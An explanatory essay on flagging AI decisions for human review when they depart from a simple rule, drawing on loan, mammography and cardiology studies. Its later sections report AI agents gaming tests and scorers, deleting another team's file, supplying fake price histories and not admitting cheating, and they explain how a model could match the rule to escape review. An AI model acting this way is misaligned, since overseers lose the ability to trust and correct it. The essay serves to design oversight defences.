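Officers added about 0.2% of the amount lent overall, but the differences between loans are more useful than this average. Their contribution was about 0.5 percentage points higher when their notes recorded that the borrower's family would help to repay, and almost as much higher when they recorded a satisfactory explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow. It was 1.0 point lower when officer and borrower came from the same town, 0.7 points lower when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in approvals, and 0.4 points lower around public holidays, a drop the study treats as a sign of tiredness.

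In July 2024 the lender began judging its officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many defaulted. Information about family support then added more value, and hometown ties did less damage. But officers lost more value on borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, where the AI's ability to handle complicated records should have helped most. Chen, Cheng and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better. Holding reviewers accountable for outcomes can therefore make them override the AI too much.

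### Fewer overrides, better aimed

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The human evaluators had either limited or rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone.

Lu explained the result in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators override it in the right cases, typically those where the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict one another, but didn't lead them to override it much more often. They mainly reversed wrongful rejections, without significantly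 increasing the number of risky approvals.

Wang, Zhang and Lu report that differences between how people and the algorithm decide led to more disagreement but didn't improve the joint decisions. Contradictions within the algorithm's reasoning did help people disagree at the right time. A difference between a points score and a model that triggers a review may likewise be of little help until the reviewer finds a specific reason for it.

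In the running example, suppose the reviewer overturns the model only when she can name a fact it lacked, such as a symptom the patient mentions at the bedside. She finds such a fact in ten of the 190 cases. By overturning the model in those ten, she corrects eight errors and introduces two, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 44. She misses 12 of the errors she was sent but still does far better than the colleague who judges every case afresh and is right 85% of the time. Doctors who admitted patients despite a low HEART score often knew such a fact, for example that the patient had heart failure.

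### Forty-eight doctors and a failing model

A reviewer also needs to notice when the model has gone wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its advice was correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

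The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The AI deteriorated faster than in most real failures, which should have made the change easier to notice. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the AI's bad advice may not explain all of the final drop.

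The first block matters most for a disagreement trigger, because the AI's 90% accuracy is nearly the same as the running model's accuracy on flagged cases. The doctors would have done better by accepting every recommendation. If reviewers had the same 81% accuracy on the 190 flagged patients, they would raise the hospital's total from 50 errors to about 65. Heart sounds alone give doctors little to judge from, though, and a doctor at the bedside could also ask questions and order tests.

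A reviewer of flagged cases is even less able to notice a decline, because she sees only the patients on whom two systems differ and seldom learns what happened to them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, rather than treating doctors, monitor the system as a whole. Hospitals and developers could do this by tracking the departure rate and checking random unflagged cases.

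### A second look at mammograms

The clearest measurements of a second look prompted by disagreement come from PRAIM, a study of breast-cancer screening in Germany reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). A radiologist first reads the images without the AI's marks, and the software checks her verdict. If she finds nothing suspicious but the AI is confident that something is there, an alert shows her where to look, and she either keeps her verdict or changes it. This feature is called the safety net.

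For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist read the images with the software. The AI's score was high enough to trigger the safety net for 3,959 of these women, or 1.5%. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 cases and changed their verdict in 1,077 of them, or 48%. These second looks led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the full group. Examinations that triggered the safety net took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI did not classify confidently.

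Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but a second radiologist also read each woman's images and might have caught some. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. The study can't show how many cancers, if any, were among the other 1,156 alerts, which radiologists rejected.

A Hungarian screening service used a design closer to the disagreement trigger. When two radiologists had cleared a woman but the AI had flagged her, a radiologist new to the case reviewed it (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*).

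| | PRAIM, Germany | Hungary, routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 15,953 |
| Disagreements a radiologist reviewed | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Women recalled as a result | 541 | 48 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 |
| Reviews per cancer found | 11 | 108 |

Both services found cancers that the ordinary process had missed or was about to miss. Both studies include authors from the companies that sell the software. The second look was worthwhile because missing a cancer is far worse than spending a few more minutes reading, and because further imaging or a biopsy can show whether the reviewer's suspicion was right.

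The checking system was also strong. Its German developers trained it on more than two million images and set it to raise very few alerts. A points score that departs from the model in 19% of cases would send reviewers about 20 times as many cases per thousand as PRAIM's alerts sent to radiologists. PRAIM therefore supports the idea of prompting a second look, but it doesn't show that a simple rule is good enough to do the prompting.

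### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to start dismissing alarms without checking them properly, which researchers call alarm fatigue. This is a well-known problem with hospital prescribing software, which checks each prescription against fixed rules about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that American clinicians overrode about half of roughly 157,000 alerts, and that about half of the overrides examined were appropriate.

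A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself. In the running example, the model is wrong in 20 of the 190 flagged cases, so a perfect reviewer would side with it, and dismiss the flag, in 89.5% of them. But the rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can correct. If she sides with the model 98% of the time, she reverses it in about four cases, so she corrects at most four of the 20 errors.

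Reviewers also have a sensible reason to stop paying attention. A reviewer who approves everything the model decides is right 89.5% of the time with no effort, while a colleague who checks carefully is right 85% of the time. If the hospital rewards only accuracy, it rewards the reviewer who doesn't check. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models how people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI can produce worse joint results.

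Reviewers who approve everything can also cause legal trouble. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) discuss a European Court of Justice judgment about Schufa, a German credit bureau. On their reading, a decision still counts as fully automated under EU data-protection law if the person who makes it draws strongly on the software's output, so a lender can't avoid the rules on such decisions by adding someone who merely confirms the model's decision.

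The most direct remedy is to send fewer weak flags. Before routine use began, the Hungarian service raised the AI's threshold to fit its radiologists' workload, which cut the share of women flagged from about 11% to 7.4%. Ng and colleagues then simulated a stricter setting on the routine cases. It would have flagged 457 women instead of 1,186 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. The screening service has to decide whether avoiding 729 reviews justifies missing one cancer, and it needs counts like these to do so.

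A hospital can measure a reviewer's attention directly by slipping old cases with known model errors into the queue and recording how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer can't examine the patients in these cases, so the test covers only errors visible in the record, but it would still show whether the reviewer is reading the cases or just clicking through them.

### What to show the reviewer, and when

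Software could show the reviewer the rule's output first, the model's output first, both with their reasons, or neither until she has formed a view. If the decision is yes-or-no and she knows that the two systems disagree, showing her either output reveals both. To hide both outputs, the software must also hide the HEART total, because she could use it to work out the rule's answer.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested what to tell people about cases that an AI hands over. They showed 198 participants photographs from automatic wildlife cameras that an AI could not classify with enough confidence, and asked whether each contained an animal. Participants did better when told that the AI had deferred the photograph to them, and worse when shown the AI's prediction.

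That favours announcing the flag and holding back the answers, but the researchers had picked photographs so that the AI's predictions were right only half the time, and advice of that quality can only distract. On the running example's flagged cases the model is right 89.5% of the time, so hiding its answer permanently would discard the best single piece of evidence. Hiding it for a few minutes would only add time to the review.

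Asking reviewers for their own view first may not stop them from simply adopting the model's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, half the doctors classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and this didn't improve their final answers. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their first answers had stayed about as accurate throughout, so many of them changed a right answer to a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led doctors to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Recording the first answer is still useful because it lets the hospital see whether the model's advice makes reviewers more or less accurate.

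Showing people the AI's reasoning had different effects in the hiring and loan experiments. In the hiring experiment, all participants decided once before seeing the AI's advice. When the screen then showed the language model's reasoning, the benefit of the extra fact fell from 18.2 points to 16.2 for a short version and 15.0 for a long one. Participants agreed with the AI more often, although they knew it lacked the most important fact. In the loan experiment, seeing reasons made overrides more accurate.

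*1 + 1 > 2?* offers a partial explanation from another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanations, but with both they predicted better and showed less gender bias. The form of the explanation probably matters too. The loan evaluators saw which factors the algorithm had weighed and could check them against the file, while the hiring participants read a fluent argument for a conclusion. The item scores of a points system are much closer to a list of factors, so a hospital should show reviewers those scores and be warier of a paragraph the model has written to justify its answer.

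None of these experiments compares showing the rule first with showing the model first. If people lean towards whatever they see first, starting with the rule would make a reviewer overturn the model more often, correcting more of its 20 errors but also reversing more of its 170 correct decisions. Starting with the model would do the opposite. A hospital that most wants to avoid missing heart attacks could start with the more cautious output, which is the rule's when the model is more lenient than the rule and the model's when it is more severe.

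Under a reasonable procedure, the doctor would learn that the software had flagged the patient, examine him, and record a provisional decision before seeing both outputs and the item scores. To change the model's decision, she would name the fact that persuaded her. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning flagged patients to this procedure or a simpler one, then comparing how many of the model's errors the doctors corrected and how many of its correct decisions they reversed.

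## Whether a model that knows the rule could exploit it

All the catch rates so far are based on the assumption that the trigger doesn't affect the model's errors. A model that misreads an unusual ECG makes the same mistake whether or not software compares its output with a HEART score. A hospital can therefore measure what share of these mistakes raise a flag and expect roughly the same share next month. A strategic model chooses its outputs partly to influence whether a person reviews them. More of its errors would be in cases that raise no flag, so a catch rate measured before it behaved this way would be too high.

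A model can become strategic without planning. Suppose the hospital finds 190 reviews per 1,000 patients too expensive and retrains the model with a small penalty each time it departs from the score. Training then rewards the model for matching the score, even for patients the score gets wrong.

### What agreement guarantees

Suppose the software lets an output through only if it is exactly the action the rule recommends for that patient, and sends every other output to a person. Every action the hospital takes without review is then one the rule would have taken. In those cases the model can do no more harm than the rule would have done alone, whatever the model is trying to achieve.

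For the flagged cases, the outcome depends on the reviewer. Let *B* be the number of errors the rule would make on all cases, *B*₁ the number it would make on the flagged ones, and *R* the number the reviewer makes on the flagged ones. Then

total errors = *B* − *B*₁ + *R*.

The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy, so the model affects the total number of errors only through which cases it sends for review. The arrangement does at least as well as the rule alone if the reviewer makes no more errors on those cases than the rule would. For the thousand patients and a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the formula gives 200 − 170 + 28.5 = 58.5 errors, the same total as before.

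The guarantee still allows many errors. A model that repeated the rule's answers would never trigger a review and would make 200 errors per 1,000 patients, 170 of which it could have avoided. Based on the earlier split by direction, 158 of those 170 are unnecessary admissions and 12 are failures to admit patients with real cardiac events, whom the model would otherwise have admitted. No individual flag can reveal these avoidable errors, but the weekly count of departures from the rule would fall to zero.

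At worst, then, the hospital has paid a lot for a model that only reproduces its baseline. A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is worth little if the baseline is poor, and the heart-attack criteria missed more than half of the blocked arteries at Stony Brook.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The rule needs accurate inputs. If a language model reads the doctor's notes and fills in the HEART items, a mistaken or slanted reading shifts both the model's output and the baseline, so the two can agree because they share the same false information. Current models sometimes invent figures for other people to rely on. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave suppliers fake price histories during a simulated year of running a vending machine. Haggling in a simulation is very different from summarising a patient's record, but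 the result shows that a hospital can't assume a model will supply honest inputs.

The comparison also has to cover the whole action. The HEART score helps decide whether to admit a patient, but the model may also choose a drug and a dose. Similarly, a model may set a loan's amount and interest rate when the scorecard only approves the loan. If the software compares only what both systems address, the guarantee covers only that, so it would not have covered the diabetes chatbots' advice on referral. When the rule and the model agree, the software could carry out the rule's recommendation instead of the model's and leave anything the rule doesn't specify to a person or a fixed default.

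A tolerance weakens the guarantee in proportion to its width. Suppose a lender lets the model's interest rate differ from the scorecard's by up to one percentage point without review. On 10,000 loans of €10,000 each, the unreviewed differences could add up to €1 million a year. If the model isn't exploiting the tolerance, small differences would probably fall on both sides and largely cancel out, but a model that is exploiting it could keep them all on the same side. The lender should therefore track the average difference inside the tolerance as well as the number of cases outside it.

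Finally, the reviewer has to be at least as accurate as the rule on the flagged cases. That is easy when the flags come from an honest model, because the rule is right in only 20 of the 190 cases. A strategic model might disagree with the rule where the rule is right. If it did so for 190 patients and agreed with all 200 of the rule's errors, a reviewer who had learned to trust the model and accepted all its answers would end up with 390 errors.

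Asking the model about its own behavior is a weak safeguard. In cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models that had tried to cheat did not consistently admit it when asked, and called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

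If doctors have time for 190 reviews and 400 cases are flagged, the software also needs a default for the other 210. It preserves the guarantee if it carries out the baseline's action in those cases, but not if it carries out the model's, whether the excess flags were deliberate or came from a faulty laboratory feed.

### Loan officers and a known cut-off

People have faced automatic rules for much longer than AI models have, and a European bank's records show how some of them responded. The bank used a formula to decide on consumer loans. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and refused anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a refusal, but they could change the details and request a new rating. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on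 whether borrowers repaid.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained a log of every scoring attempt from a little-used risk system. Most officers didn't know the log existed. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers entered 242,011 applications and made 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

One application from May 2009 shows how an officer could use the extra attempts. A customer with debts of €23,000 wanted to borrow €4,000, and the system returned a 12 when the cut-off was 11. The officer raised the monthly income she had entered from €1,900 to €1,950, which left the result at 12, then lowered the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. She rejected the application by hand, tried debts of €19,000, got another 12, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan, all in 13 minutes.

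The bank had tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on 1 January 2009 because of the financial crisis, without lowering its officers' sales targets. The table shows the average number of attempts per application for each first rating. Ratings that failed the cut-off are in bold.

| First rating | Attempts in 2008, cut-off 14 | Attempts from 2009, cut-off 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | **2.76** |
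| 14 | 2.09 | **2.58** |
| 15 | **3.23** | **2.73** |

In both periods the number of attempts jumped just past the cut-off, and the jump moved when the cut-off did. Of roughly 35,400 applications that failed at first, about 5,600 passed by the last attempt.

Berg and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in the number of attempts went with a default rate 10% to 15% higher, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers. Some of the extra attempts must have been honest corrections of typing errors, but those shouldn't predict default. The higher default rate was concentrated at the cut-off. Among loans that ended with a rating of 14 in 2008, 7.09% of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 12.15% of those with more. From 2009, the figures at a rating of 11 were 7.83% and 10.11%. The first rating also predicted default, but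 the change between the first and last ratings added no useful information.

Officers chose which applications to persist with, so persistence may partly reflect weaknesses in the applicants that the data don't show. Those weaknesses would not easily explain why the extra attempts followed the cut-off when it moved. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the journal version, calls the manipulation widespread.

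The ratings changed only through the information that officers controlled. Among applications that failed at first, the financial score, which combines income, costs, assets and debts, rose by an average of 0.188 between the first and last attempts. The score from an outside credit bureau rose by 0.007, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the scores for the customer's history with the bank hardly changed. Officers also made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on that history.

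The bank already checked a random sample of loan files against their documents, but this did not stop the practice. An officer had to file proof of income, but she could understate a customer's debts by leaving some out. Berg and colleagues found that loans defaulted more often when officers had lowered the recorded debts and costs.

These results can't show how often an AI model would do the same, because a model has no bonus. But they show that a fully automatic rule offers little protection when the person who supplies its inputs gains from its answer and can try again.

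### Secret formulas and random audits

The officers could find the cut-off because the system answered them immediately. Tax authorities deal with the same problem by hiding the formula. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives each individual return a discriminant function (DIF) score for how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Uses Secret Computer Scores To Select Tax Returns for Auditing* (2011) quotes a tax lawyer who called the process "highly secretive within the service". According to *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, the person who decides whether to audit a return is usually not the one who audits it.

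The IRS also audits some returns at random and uses the results to set the formula's weights. One version drew on about 50,000 of these audits, according to Asian Journal's *How IRS scores your income tax returns for audit Part 3*. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007), random audits are valuable mainly because they show the IRS whom to pick for ordinary audits. If the IRS audited only high-scoring returns, it would learn nothing about evasion that the formula misses. Random audits also mean that any return can be audited, however ordinary it looks.

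When the formula is secret, taxpayers can't check whether it treats them fairly. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) reports that Congress had raised concerns about how the IRS selected returns. An organisation that hid its baseline would likewise lose much of the benefit of keeping it simple.

A simple baseline is also hard to hide from a capable model. The HEART score's five items appear in many publications, so a language model's training data very likely included them. Even a private rule with five inputs is easy to infer from enough examples. A model that gets every flag back as feedback could learn from thousands of flags, whereas a taxpayer files once a year and learns at most whether an audit followed.

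A hospital can resolve most of this tension by letting doctors, patients and auditors see the rule while keeping the flags and the reviewers' verdicts out of the model's inputs and training data, though it gives up some useful training examples. The hospital can also announce that it reviews a random 2% of the cases where the rule and the model agree, because nobody can predict which cases the software will draw.

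### Cheating by current models

This matters for AI only if models try to pass a check at the expense of the task. Some do, at very different rates. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up shared disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

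Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, so the choice of model may matter more than any refinement of the trigger.

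An experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is closer to the case where a model knows the baseline. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission. A known baseline is much like those visible tests, because decisions that match it go through without review. However, neither Vaid nor Gray Swan tested a disagreement trigger, and a yes-or-no medical decision leaves far less room for shortcuts than a programming task.

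Trials before deployment may not settle whether a model could exploit the rule, because models can detect that they may be under test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) aims to measure this tendency.

### Protecting the inputs and adding rules

The bank's records suggest that the most valuable defence is to take the rule's inputs from sources the model can't alter. A hospital can send troponin results straight from the laboratory to the software that adds up the score, and take the patient's age from the registration desk. A lender can get an applicant's debts from the credit bureau. The software should store the inputs before the model produces its output and log every later change, so that a second or third attempt is visible. The bank kept such a log but rarely checked it.

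Some inputs have no source independent of the model. If the only account of a patient's chest pain is the model's summary, the software can assume the worst and give the history item 2 points. The man of 58 would then score 4 instead of 3, and a recommendation from the model to send him home would need a doctor's approval. This would cause more false alarms, so it would be better for a nurse to score the history.

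A second rule lowers the maximum number of unreviewed errors a strategic model can cause. Suppose the software lets a yes-or-no decision through only if the model agrees with two rules, each wrong for 200 patients in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both rules are wrong for 40 patients, so the maximum falls from 200 to 40. But the rules contradict each other for 320 patients, and a person has to review all of those because no answer can match both rules. If the rules share 120 errors, the maximum is 120 unreviewed errors and the minimum workload is 160 reviews. With independent errors, using one of the two rules at random for each patient halves the minimum workload to 160 reviews but raises the maximum back to 200 unreviewed errors.

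In other designs, a weaker but more trusted model watches a stronger one and alerts a person. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

### Random review of agreements

No set of rules can reveal a bad decision that matches all of them, so a person has to look at some agreements as well. Random sampling, which the hospital needs anyway to measure missed errors, does both jobs. If the software sends each agreement to review with probability *p*, the reviewer recognises a bad case with probability *q*, and there are *n* bad cases, the chance of finding at least one is

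1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ.

The chance of finding at least one of 50 bad cases (*n* = 50) is 64% when *p* = 2% and *q* = 100%. The table gives the chance for other values of *p* and *q*.

| Share of agreements reviewed | Reviewer recognises every bad case | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 39% | 10% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% | 22% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 39% |

Recognition matters as much as the number of reviews, because the formula contains only their product. It is also likely to be worse here than for flagged cases, because the rule and the model agree, nothing suggests where to look, and the reviewer's only evidence is often a record the model may have helped to write. Examining the patient again, or checking his outcome thirty days later, would raise the chance of recognition.

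A single case in which the model and the rule agree on a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is matching the rule to avoid review, since an honest model sometimes makes the same mistake as the rule. In the example of a thousand patients, 30 of the 810 agreements are wrong, so a random sample of 50 agreements would contain about two errors. If the model always repeated the rule's answer, a sample of 50 would contain about ten. The hospital should therefore compare the error rate among agreements with the usual rate.

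People may also behave better because they expect a review. If 2% of cases are reviewed and a review always exposes cheating, a person who weighs only gains and losses is better off honest only if the penalty is at least 49 times what she gains by cheating. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad cases, the penalty must be at least 99 times the gain. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more accurately and passed on more bad news, because a problem exposed by a successor would hurt their careers more than one they had reported themselves. A successor who takes over the whole file is much more likely to find a problem than a reviewer who checks 2% of cases.

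Deterrence may not carry over to AI models, which have no careers to protect. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they had seen. Rejection is a mild penalty. A developer could impose heavier penalties in training, but that might also teach a model to avoid detection. A hospital should rely on random review to find bad decisions, not to prevent them, and should decide in advance how many bad decisions would lead it to suspend the model.
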